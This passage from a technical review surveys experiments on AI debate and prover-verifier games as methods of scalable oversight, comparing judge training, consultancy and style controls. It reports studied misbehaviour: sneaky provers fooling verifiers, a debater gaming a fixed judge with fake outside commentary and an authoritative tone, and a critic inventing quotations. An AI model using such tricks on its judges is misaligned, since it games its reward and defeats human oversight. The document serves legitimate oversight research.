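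However, telling a model to hold a belief doesn't mean that it holds it. The prompt asked the model to answer authentically from its assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false view may have been playing its assigned role.

### A better result on COVID-19 claims

Assigned beliefs did much less harm in an earlier experiment. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested 121 factual claims about COVID-19 on people with mainstream or sceptical views of the pandemic. They also gave GPT-4o personas that copied the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. After a debate, GPT-4o with a persona was right 78.5% of the time, people 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%.

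The two studies appear to disagree about whether AI judges can overcome a prior belief, but they tested different things.

| | COVID-19 claims | Science and technology claims |
|---|---|---|
| Prior belief | Mainstream or sceptical about the pandemic | True or false about the topic in general |
| People's accuracy before the debate, by belief | 64% and 62% | 62% and 20% |
| Debaters | GPT-4o, with reference sources | Claude Opus 4.5, without sources |
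| Questions from the judge during a debate | Yes | No |

The second row probably matters most. A sceptic was almost as likely as anyone else to be right about a particular COVID-19 claim, such as whether cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones, so a sceptical persona did not commit the judge to wrong answers. In the later study, the false general belief was meant to imply the false statement, so a judge that stuck to its instructions would nearly always be wrong. Half of the judges were given the false belief, so average accuracy would be near 50% if all the judges stuck to their instructions.

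The sources also matter, because debaters who can cite scientific papers give the judge information it may not have. This is a different kind of help from arguing about facts a model has already learned. It is less clear why the personas beat plain GPT-4o by nearly nine points.

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether debaters gain from knowing the judge's persona. The 78.5% accuracy comes from debates in which both debaters had read it. When neither had, accuracy was 77.3%. Tailoring arguments to the judge therefore didn't visibly reduce accuracy, perhaps because both sides could do it. However, these debaters had not been trained to win, and training could make them better at using what they know about the judge.

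People in this experiment also tended to keep their errors. Among those with mainstream views, 28.9% of verdicts were wrong after a debate. In 8.6% of sessions, the judge had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The other 20.3%, about seven in ten of the errors, were wrong answers that the judge had held from the start. In consultancy, where the advisor was unopposed, judges switched from right to wrong much more often, in 22.9% of sessions.

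### Juries that share a belief

Carro and colleagues also tested juries of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They gave a bare majority of each jury the same general belief, which was true in half of the juries and false in the other half. When juries of three voted, accuracy went from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, which is not a significant change. Weighting the votes by confidence did not produce a significant gain either, and juries of seven did no better than juries of three.

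The scores of single judges predict roughly this result, in which voting preserved the majority's initial belief. If each judge with the true belief is right 93.4% of the time, each judge with the false belief is right 8.1% of the time, and their errors are otherwise independent, a panel of three is right 88% of the time when most of its judges hold the true belief and 15% when most hold the false one. The average of the two is 51%.

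Letting the copies discuss the case did not help. In discussions after the debate, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer in 26% of cases, while those with the false belief adopted it in only 18%. Forcing the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

The one clear gain came from panels of seven, drawn from five models with varied personas. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, though it had been 61.3% before the debate. Both the models and the personas varied, so the effect of one can't be separated from the effect of the other.

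Human juries did better. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate in a chat room, but the discussion did not improve accuracy.

### Separating prior belief from style

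A judge that ignores the debate and keeps its view is not following style, even if the side it picks gave the longer speech. But an unchanged verdict does not prove that the judge ignored the debate. Suppose a judge is 90% sure that 91 is prime, so its log-odds are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. It then reads a debate that it treats as evidence against this, and it takes such evidence to be right 70% of the time. This subtracts ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, leaving log-odds of 1.35, or 79%. The judge still answers "prime", although it has given the debate the weight it thought the debate deserved. A judge that ignored the debate would still be at 90%. Researchers therefore need to record confidence as well as verdicts, both before and after the debate.

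To estimate the influences together, they could extend the model from the detective debates:

logit P(choose A) = α + β*X* + γ*B* + δ*T*.

Here *B* is 1 if the judge favoured side A before the debate and −1 if it favoured the other side, and *T* is 1 if A is right and −1 if A is wrong. A judge that follows rhetoric has a large β, and one that sticks to its prior belief has a large γ. A judge that reads both sides fairly but cannot spot the error has small values for all three. A judge that tracks the truth has a large δ. If A always speaks first, and each question appears with the true side in both positions, α measures the preference for the first speaker.

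The detective experiment varied the rhetoric and which side was true, but did not record whom people suspected before the accusations began. The studies of prior belief recorded initial verdicts but did not vary the rhetoric. Asking people in the detective experiment for their initial suspicions would provide the missing data, although stating a suspicion early might also make them more reluctant to drop it. Comparing them with a second group that judged the same debates without being asked would show whether this happened.

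## Experiments that train the judge

The judges in the experiments on whole debates were either people or general-purpose models following instructions. To find out what a model learns from judging, researchers have to train it on debates and then test it on new questions. They must decide what to use as labels and whether the debaters keep adapting while the judge trains.

### A judge trained on correct answers

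In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan trained the debaters and the judge at the same time. The debaters could read a short story. The judge saw only a question about it, two possible answers and one speech for each answer. Neither debater saw the other's speech. Software compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones. The more strongly the judge favoured an answer, the larger the reward for the speech defending it and the penalty for the other speech. The judge learned to predict the correct answer from the speeches.

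The judge trained on 1,586 questions and was tested on another 500. A second, blind judge trained on the same questions and labels but was never given the speeches. These are both judges' accuracies on the 500 test questions, in per cent.

| Training step | Judge | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1 | 67.2 | 5.9 |
| 25 | 74.7 | 66.0 | 8.7 |
| 50 | 77.7 | 67.0 | 10.7 |

The blind judge probably beats the 50% expected from guessing because some wrong answers look implausible even without the story. If training had taught the judge how question writers tend to phrase correct answers, the blind judge should have improved too. Memorised answers can't explain the gain either, since all the test questions were new. So the judge must have got better at using the speeches. With 500 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, although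 testing both versions of the judge on the same questions makes the comparison more precise.

The blind judge is the question-only control from the section on partial-input tests, so it can't show what the judge relied on in the speeches. If the debater with the true answer usually finds more passages to quote, the judge could improve by counting the verification marks without reading the quotations. Blanking out the quotations but keeping the marks would test this, and training a small model on word counts would test whether the judge could have relied on length. Radhakrishnan reports neither test.

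### How much debater skill still mattered

Radhakrishnan also rated different versions of the debater on the Elo scale, which chess players use. A lead of *d* points corresponds to a probability of winning of

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Training the debaters for longer made them stronger, as did having them write several speeches and submit the one the judge found most convincing. When the two debaters differed in skill, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on whether the stronger one argued for the true answer. Training the judge reduced this dependence, but much of it remained.

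The Elo formula also gives a rough estimate of the advantage of arguing for the true answer. When the debaters were equally skilled, the true side won 77.7% of debates in front of the fully trained judge, which corresponds to a lead of 217 Elo points. It won 73.1% in front of the untrained judge, which corresponds to 174 points. If the effects of skill and truth add up on this scale, a debater with a false answer needs to be rated about 217 points higher than its opponent to win half of its debates in front of the trained judge.

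The judge's decisions depend on the debaters' skill, which shows that strong debaters can win with false answers. It doesn't show how they win, since a debater can earn a high rating through style or by choosing more misleading quotations. Advocates of debate also hope that judges become more accurate as both debaters improve together, but Radhakrishnan found no strong effect of this kind.

### A judge trained on human verdicts

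Arnesen and colleagues used the same kind of reading questions, but trained the judge first and kept it fixed while the debaters trained. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from earlier experiments. The labels were the verdicts and stated confidence of human judges, and roughly 10% of the verdicts were wrong.

Before this training, the model sided with lone consultants too often, in 72% of cases, and its stated probabilities were overconfident. Training made it more accurate and much better calibrated, and removed its tendency to agree. The trained judge sided with the first version of the consultant too rarely, in 36% of cases, and with the fully trained version in about 50%. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the first version argued less well than the people and GPT-4 models in the judge's training data, or wrote differently from them. If it only wrote differently,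 the judge was reacting to style, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

A judge that learns to predict human verdicts can also learn the cues that people follow. In the human debates of Michael and colleagues, rhetoric and style accounted for 8% of wrong verdicts. About 10% of all verdicts in the training data were wrong. If the 8% share held there too, fewer than 1% of all labels would be wrong because of style. But people can also reach the right verdict by following style, so removing the wrong labels would not remove the cue from the training data.

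### What the debaters learned

The debaters, based on a much smaller Llama 3 model, were then trained to raise this judge's confidence in their side, without being told which answers were correct. The judge was about four percentage points more accurate when the final version of the debater argued against itself than when the initial version did, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Training consultants to persuade the same judge did not clearly improve its accuracy.

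Arnesen and colleagues argue that a superficial trick could not have produced the debaters' gain. Both sides in these debates were copies of one model, so both could use the trick. If it worked equally well for true and false answers, accuracy would stay the same. The debaters must therefore have learned something that helps the true side more.

Their speeches suggest it was quoting more, since the final version quoted 96% more words from the story than the initial one. A true answer usually has more support in the story, so it should benefit more from added quotes. The judge could have gained from reading this evidence or from noticing which side had more of it, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

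By the end of training, the consultants used 70% fewer quotations, although this estimate is very noisy. In their second speeches, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from their first. They may also have learned tricks that worked only on their own judge. When an untrained GPT-4o judged successive versions of each model, the debaters' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with those given by the original judge, compared with only 0.51 for the consultants. The debaters' strategies worked on both judges, but a style that appeals to both could also produce this high correlation.

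Arnesen and colleagues also compared four ways of presenting the arguments. The accuracies are averages over all the versions of the models.

| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer, in separate sessions | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together | 75% |
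| Debate | Both sides, with replies | 77% |

Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's verdicts from two transcripts, one with a consultant arguing for each answer. This corrects for the judge's tendency to agree with the consultant. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.8 after reading A's consultant, and gives B a probability of 0.7 after reading B's, then A's two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3. Their average is (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55, which is nearly neutral even though the judge agreed with both consultants.

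Debate raised accuracy by only two points over double consultancy, in which the two sides never reply to each other. Debates with one speech per side gave the same accuracy as debates with replies. Refutation therefore seems to have mattered little here, although the original debate proposal relied on debaters refuting each other's lies. Seeing both sides together mattered more, but it also lets a judge compare the speeches' lengths.

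Training speakers against an opponent did seem to matter. A debate with one speech per side looks the same to the judge as a double consultancy, so any difference must come from how the speakers were trained. At every point measured in the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with speakers trained for debate than with speakers trained for consultancy, although the final difference was not statistically significant.

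### A judge that learns while the agents adapt

In on-policy judge training, the judge trains on speeches from the debaters it judges. Radhakrishnan trained a judge this way, but Arnesen and colleagues did not. A 2026 experiment applied the idea to a new version of the pixel game from the original debate proposal.

The researchers divided each image into 36 cells, and the judge saw four of them. In consultancy, one agent saw the whole image, named a class (such as the digit 7) and chose all four cells. In the basic form of debate, the first agent named a class, and each agent revealed two cells. The second agent tried to lower the judge's confidence in that class. The agents were search procedures that looked for the best moves against the current judge. After each batch of games, the researchers trained the judge for one step on the true classes, and the agents searched again.

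As a control, the researchers trained other judges on debates in which they had shuffled the record of who revealed each cell. In the two-turn version, each agent reveals both its cells at once, and in the four-turn version, the agents alternate, revealing one cell per turn. Here are the judges' accuracies on handwritten digits, in per cent.

| The judge sees | Turns | Consultancy | Debate | Debate, shuffled |
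|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells only | 2 | 95.8 | 92.3 | 87.0 |
| Cells only | 4 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 73.7 |
| Cells and first agent's claim | 2 | 94.4 | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| Cells and first agent's claim | 4 | 94.4 | 88.9 | 87.9 |

When the judge saw only the cells, it scored 5 to 12 points higher if it knew which agent had revealed each one. It may have used this information to work out which digit the first agent was defending, which is a simpler explanation than that it learned to treat the cells as moves in a contest. The lower half of the table supports the simpler explanation, because knowing who had revealed the cells made little difference once the judge could see the claim.

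### Why the judge learned to defer

When the judge could see the claim, its accuracy almost exactly equalled the share of claims that were true. It had mostly learned to accept what the first agent said, even though that agent's goal was to win and did not include honesty.

The agent names the class that the judge will score highest. If the judge accepted every claim, the agent would have no reason to prefer the true class. The judge would then make many mistakes, and training would teach it to give lower scores to claims that the cells contradict. Once false claims score worse than true ones on most images, the agent mostly names the true class, and the judge's most accurate policy is to accept the agent's claims.

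Suppose 94% of claims are true, so the odds that a claim is true are about 16 to 1 before the judge sees any cells. The judge should then reject a claim only if the cells it sees are more than 16 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Four cells will rarely provide such strong evidence. The best judge therefore rejects only the lies it can detect, but the threat of rejection keeps the other claims mostly honest.

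This also limits what we can conclude from the judge's accuracy. Most of its verdicts are correct because the claims are correct, and a different agent might make false claims that the judge has not learned to detect. The researchers did not test the trained judge against such an agent.

The method failed when the judge was trained only to rate whether the claim was correct. The judge's training error fell steadily, but with ten classes to choose from, the agent's claims were right only about 10% of the time for ten of the thirteen judges, and 20% at best. This is probably because such a judge can do well when claims are predictably false. If 90% of them are false, rejecting every claim is right 90% of the time, and nothing in the judge's training favours true claims. A judge that has to name the class gets no credit for a correct rejection unless it also finds the right class.

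The rules for the second agent mattered too. In one version, it had to name a class before revealing its cells, and it often named the same one as the first agent. When they agreed, neither agent had a reason to reveal informative cells. A judge that saw only the cells they revealed was right 58% of the time, slightly less often than one that saw random cells, although up to 94% of the first agent's claims were true.

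Pixels have no tone or length, but one variant added something like a style cue by letting the agents attach a one or a zero, with no fixed meaning, to each cell. The judges learned to respond to these signals, which mostly repeated the first agent's claim. Accuracy in two-turn debates hardly changed, at 71.9% with the signals and 71.7% without them on one set of clothing images.

### The same game with a fixed judge

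The researchers also trained a judge on random cells and then froze it. To vary how hard the agents optimised against it, they used quantilizers, which choose at random from a set number of the best options. An agent is stronger when this set is smaller, and it chooses cells at random if the set contains every option. The table shows the percentage of the time that the first agent named the true class. "Whitened" images have had simple statistical differences between the classes removed.

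| Images | Random cells | Consultancy, full strength | Two-turn debate, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.0 |
| Clothing | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.5 |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.3 |
| Photographs | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| Photographs, whitened | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

A full-strength consultant finds rare sets of cells that make the frozen judge confident in the wrong class. In debate, the opponent chooses half of the cells and can usually prevent this. But debate was never much better than letting the agent name the class that scored best on average over random cells. The opponent seems to have protected the judge from exploitation without helping it recognise images it would otherwise have got wrong.

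Training the judge gave similar protection. On the whitened clothing images, the share of true claims in consultancy rose from 50.6% with the frozen judge to 75.5% with one trained on-policy. In two-turn debate it rose only from 73.3% to 75.4%, so debate's advantage disappeared. Some of the improvement in consultancy may have come from weaker opponents, because agents facing trained judges searched only 1,296 options, while those facing the frozen judge searched all 58,905 sets of four cells. Unlike the frozen judge, the trained judges also saw the agent's claim.

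When an experiment finds debate better than consultancy, the reason may therefore be only that its judge was easy to exploit. But these judges were small image classifiers. A language model might gain more from an opponent who can explain why an argument fails, which is impossible with four cells.

### Provers whose format gave them away

In a prover-verifier game, a prover writes a solution and a weaker verifier estimates whether it is correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained both models on school mathematics problems with known answers. The same prover had to convince the verifier with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and with incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role.

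Training alternated between the verifier and the prover. In each round, the verifier restarted from the same initial model and trained on correct and incorrect solutions, including those from earlier provers. It learned to score solutions by the same formula as an ordinary reward model, with correctness in place of human preference. The prover then trained against the new verifier.

Kirchner and colleagues saw that the verifier could learn to recognise which prover wrote a solution instead of checking the mathematics. Most correct solutions came from the helpful prover and most incorrect ones from the sneaky prover, so the verifier could exploit any difference in format between the two. To find out how easy this would be, the researchers trained a very small classifier to tell the provers apart. By the end of the first round, it did so almost perfectly, with an AUROC close to 1. In the last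 round, its AUROC stayed near 0.5, the level of chance.

An alternative reward gave the prover a fixed penalty whenever its answer didn't fit its role, and otherwise the verifier's score. With this reward, the provers' styles stayed easy to tell apart throughout training. Unlike with the main reward, the sneaky prover did not consistently need more training to fool each new verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned the provers' formats and so gained little ability to detect errors. However, the two rewards differ in other ways, and the classifier's results show only that the verifier could have relied on style, not that it did.

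A second test is harder to pass by recognising the author, because all the solutions came from the helpful prover. The verifier had to choose the best of several solutions, half of them correct. Later verifiers did better, which suggests that they had learned more than how to tell the provers apart. But each verifier chose among solutions from its own round's prover, so later provers may have written solutions that were easier to check. A single author's wrong solutions can also differ from its right ones in length or format, so a verifier could still choose by style.

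The sneaky solutions changed as the formats became more alike. An early one discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" instead of solving the problem. A later one calculated, in orderly steps, the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raised the number of gallons from three to four and made the final answer wrong. A verifier fooled by this solution may have missed a plausible error without being swayed by style.

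Retraining made the smaller verifiers much harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers against new provers trained only to deceive. Verifiers with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack after the first round, at least within the 8,000 training steps allowed. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fourth retraining. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes.

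Capable models can resist some deception without any such training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend wrong answers to difficult science questions before a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers, or 18 of 198 when Sonnet was told that its judge was a smaller model and that its defence should stay convincing. But Sonnet was prompted rather than trained to fool Haiku, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an opponent optimised for that task would succeed.

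### Later language-model verifiers

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) changes the game, which weakens the link between who wrote a solution and whether it is correct. A solver first trains only to find right answers. A faithful translator then rewrites its solution so that the verifier can check it, keeping the solver's answer even when it is wrong. A sneaky translator argues for a wrong answer.

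The solver was right on 57% of test problems, so many of the faithful translator's solutions were wrong too. Suppose half of the solutions come from each translator and the sneaky one is always wrong. A verifier that accepts everything from the faithful translator and rejects everything from the sneaky one is right in

0.5 × 0.57 + 0.5 × 1 = 78.5%

of cases. Rejecting every solution would already be right in 71.5%, so recognising the author adds only seven points. If the helpful author were always right, recognising it would add 50.

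The second verifier was harder to fool than the first. Kim and Lee also noticed that the faithful solutions became shorter and more structured as training went on. They did not test whether this made the solutions easier to check or was just a format the verifier scored higher.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) trained verifiers on computer code. GPT-4o played the provers, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, as the verifier, had to decide whether a program met its specification. Each faulty program was a correct one with a bug inserted, typically by changing about seven characters. Correct and faulty programs therefore looked almost the same, although the provers' messages about them could differ in style.

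Both models trained for eight rounds on the exchanges in which the verifier had reached the right verdict. Every form of interaction, including debate, made the verifier somewhat more accurate than training alone on the code did. The largest gains, of about 11%, came from protocols that let the verifier question one or two provers over several turns.

Some of this advantage may have come from the training method. The lone verifier rejected most programs at first. The next round's training data included its correct rejections but not its mistaken rejections of good programs, so it learned to reject even more. The verifier in debate had the same problem. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some verdicts with the correct ones, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while average accuracy in the interactive protocols changed little.

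*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) used debates between strong models to help train a weaker one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on preference data usually made judges of ordinary answer pairs more robust. This is encouraging, but such judges compare finished answers, and nobody is adapting to the judge as debaters would.

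### Which experiments tested for style

None of the experiments that trained judges on arguments tested whether changing the style of a full transcript changed the trained judge's verdict, but several included relevant controls.

| Experiment | Labels | Does the judge train on its current opponents? | Closest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan | Correct answers | Yes | A judge that saw no speeches |
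| Arnesen and colleagues | Human verdicts | No | Quotation counts and a second judge |
| Image experiment | Correct classes | Yes | Shuffled record of who revealed each cell |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Correct answers | Yes, in rounds | A classifier that identified the author |
| Kim and Lee | Correct answers | Yes, in rounds | None |
| Hammond and Adam-Day | Correct verdicts on code | Yes, in rounds | A verifier that saw no arguments |

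Only Kirchner and colleagues directly measured a possible style shortcut, and they did so in the training data. The other experiments show that judges can become more accurate or harder to fool, which could happen whether or not they rely more on style. The theory predicts that on-policy training weakens a cue once both sides can copy it, while training on a fixed set of transcripts preserves it. The fall in the classifier's AUROC from nearly 1 to about 0.5 fits the first prediction.

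To test the predictions on debates, researchers could save a judge at several points in training and run the style test and the truth test on each version. If the judge were learning to track the truth, later versions should respond less to changes in style and more to changes in decisive facts. The comparison should also include a judge trained for just as long on old transcripts, to show whether any improvement came from the adapting debaters or from more training.

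## Experiments that optimise debaters against a fixed judge

Optimising debaters against a fixed judge tests the judge harder than any ready-made set of transcripts, because the debaters can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test for. When judge hacking occurs, the judge's approval rises while the share of correct answers stalls or falls, a pattern researchers can detect only on questions with known answers.

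### Choosing the most persuasive argument

Best-of-N selection optimises a debater without training it. The debater writes N versions of a speech, a model scores how likely each is to persuade the judge, and the judge sees only the highest-scoring version. Increasing N strengthens the optimisation.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, applied this method to reading comprehension questions. As in Radhakrishnan's experiment, only the debaters could read the story, and software checked their quotations. GPT-4-Turbo chose the best version of each speech without seeing the story. These are the accuracies, in per cent, with the best of 16 versions.

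| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

Khan and colleagues then built 20 debaters of varying persuasiveness from four models. When each debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. In consultancy, the judge became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive, because selection helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. Arnesen and colleagues later found a similar contrast with trained debaters and consultants.

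The trend for debaters comes only partly from optimisation. The choice of model affected persuasiveness more than selection did, so much of the comparison is between strong and weak models. Stronger debaters also used more genuine quotations, which gave the judge more evidence. The models sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which makes the truth look easier to defend than it would be against a debater that kept arguing for the wrong answer.

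Khan and colleagues had to limit the influence of style to get this result. When they told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, GPT-4-Turbo rated the longer speeches higher. In early experiments, they couldn't tell whether a revised speech won because it was better or because it was longer, so they discarded speeches outside 70 to 150 words. They also had the judge read every debate in both orders. Their main result holds for debaters that cannot gain much from length.

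The researchers also varied what the judge could read. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone, lower with quotations and arguments, and lowest with arguments alone. The arguments helped the false side, but this may be because they contained false claims rather than because of their style.

### Questions without a hidden text

A judge that cannot read the story depends on the debaters for information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate helps without this dependence. It compared nine tasks, most of which gave the judge the same information as the debaters. On the text-only tasks of this kind, such as mathematics and logic, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 judged slightly better after reading a debate, while Gemini Pro 1.5, which also played the debaters, judged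 worse.

Picking the most persuasive of four speeches raised the debaters' ratings but did not substantially change the judge's accuracy. The 2024 paper calls this a mildly negative sign for debate training. This optimisation was weak, though, because there were only four speeches to choose from and the debaters' model picked among them, not the judge.

Another comparison is closer to training because the model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Without an opponent, it convinced the judge about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at spotting wrong answers but somewhat worse at confirming right ones. Using debate as a training reward would therefore be less likely to reinforce the model's mistakes, but it would also reward some correct answers less.

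### Optimising each side separately

Selection also lets researchers strengthen one side without changing the other. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, did this on 28 questions, a mix of programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged every exchange with a single word, and its probability of answering "yes" was the score.

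With so many samples, the effect of selection follows from a formula. Rank *K* solutions by score, from 1 for the worst to *K* for the best. If somebody draws *n* of them at random, with replacement, and keeps the best, the solution with rank *r* is the one kept with probability

(*r*/*K*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*K*)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no draw beats this solution, and the second is the chance that every draw is worse. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the solution the judge scores highest has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a random pick. To optimise the critic too, the researchers give more weight to the critiques that lower a solution's score the most, average the resulting scores, and then select among the solutions.

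Without a critic, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the visual puzzles. On the programming problems, it raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, but optimising the critic barely changed accuracy further. A rebuttal helped on the programming problems and the puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs, where letting the solver think for longer worked better than debate.

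The experiment had too few questions to detect a small benefit from a stronger critic. A follow-up analysis explains part of the result. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques removed noise, which considerably improved the choice of solution. Using the same number of critiques to find the most damaging one added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

One of the programming problems shows what selection can reward in a critic. The task was to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and the proposed formula was wrong. Two critiques tested the formula on a centre with two endpoints, for which it gives 6. One critique also got 6 as the true answer, found no error, and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. The other got 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

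Arcadia Alignment counts the second critique as a successful counterexample, and this case does refute the formula. But the correct answer is 5: one step to the first endpoint, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other endpoint. Both critics miscalculated, and selection favoured the mistake that contradicted the solution. A critic that made the same kind of mistake about a correct formula might have been just as convincing.

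### Debate training on competition mathematics

Selection can only choose from what a model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually build up behaviour that the model would almost never have shown at the start, including tricks that work on every question. Kenton and colleagues used reinforcement learning in their 2026 experiment with Alice, who solves mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticises her solutions.

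A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained Alice without Bob, and trained her on the true answers instead of the judge's verdicts. The table gives Alice's highest accuracy on the held-out problems.

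| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 72.63% |
| Judge, with debate | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

Training on the true answers shows roughly how much there was to gain. Debate closed this share of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11/4.67 ≈ 45%.

Because the gap is small, the percentage is sensitive to small changes in the results. If debate's peak had been one point lower, it would have closed only 24% of the gap. The figures come from three runs without an opponent, four with debate and one with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

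Without an opponent, Alice's accuracy fell after its peak while her reward kept rising. With debate, her accuracy levelled off near its peak. Developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training, so a method that is safe to run for too long is more useful to them than two extra points at the peak.

### Measuring the judge's decline

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Let *TP* be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *FN* the correct ones it rejects, *FP* the wrong ones it accepts and *TN* the wrong ones it rejects. Then

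MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*)/√((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and that the judge accepts 70 of the correct ones and 5 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 90% and its MCC is 0.73. After training, it accepts 74 of the correct solutions and 20 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only to 79%, because most solutions are still correct, but its MCC falls to 0.34.

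In the real experiment, the MCC declined steadily when Alice had no opponent and stayed stable for much longer with debate. The judge's weights never changed, so any decline came from what Alice wrote.

When trained without an opponent, the debater learned to add commentary that was presented as someone else's assessment of its solution. This commentary appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The debater also used authoritative language, skipped steps and claimed that some problems were flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The commentary and authoritative tone are style cues because they have no bearing on whether an answer is right, whereas a skipped step can hide a mistake from the judge.

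Alice did not develop the same behaviour when Bob was in the game, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared problems flawed. Kenton and colleagues do not know exactly how debate prevented it. Bob may have attacked the tricks directly, or his critique may have given the judge something more useful to think about.

### Why the critics needed a word limit

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of Bob's critiques. The critiques grew longer and Bob soon won on almost every problem, which they attribute to the judge's preference for long texts. Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced Bob's reward in proportion to any excess. Training was stable with all three limits.

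The limits removed only one style cue. Bob still used bold type, capital letters and demands for a particular verdict alongside his specific objections, and he became more aggressive when limited to 150 words. Some objections identified real gaps in Alice's reasoning, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In most runs, his prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because his reward came only from the judge's rejections.

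Debate protected the judge from Alice only after the researchers had restricted how Bob could influence it. A limit also keeps Bob from explaining a subtle error at length, even when the judge needs the explanation. Kenton and colleagues nevertheless think that debate training leads to hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players.

They tolerate some bad behaviour from Bob because developers would use only Alice's first answer after training and discard his critiques. For this purpose, a dishonest critique is harmless if it still makes wrong solutions less rewarding than right ones.

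### Rebuttals for a weaker judge

Bob's tricks worked better on a weaker judge. To create one, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. It then relied much more on the players' statements. Bob began to bluff, for example by making up quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often accepted his claims.

The judge's verdicts tracked correctness best when Alice gave a rebuttal, less well when there was only Bob's critique, and worst when Alice had no opponent. With a rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate as she was under the stronger judge without one. Her rebuttals, with their capital letters and accusations, were no more restrained than Bob's critiques, but the judge focused more on the mathematics.

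The stronger judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, probably because Bob had damaged its verdicts less. Rebuttals also made little difference in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which did not train the debaters. Most of the benefit there came from the critic's first message, if the judge checked it.

### Other ways to protect the judge

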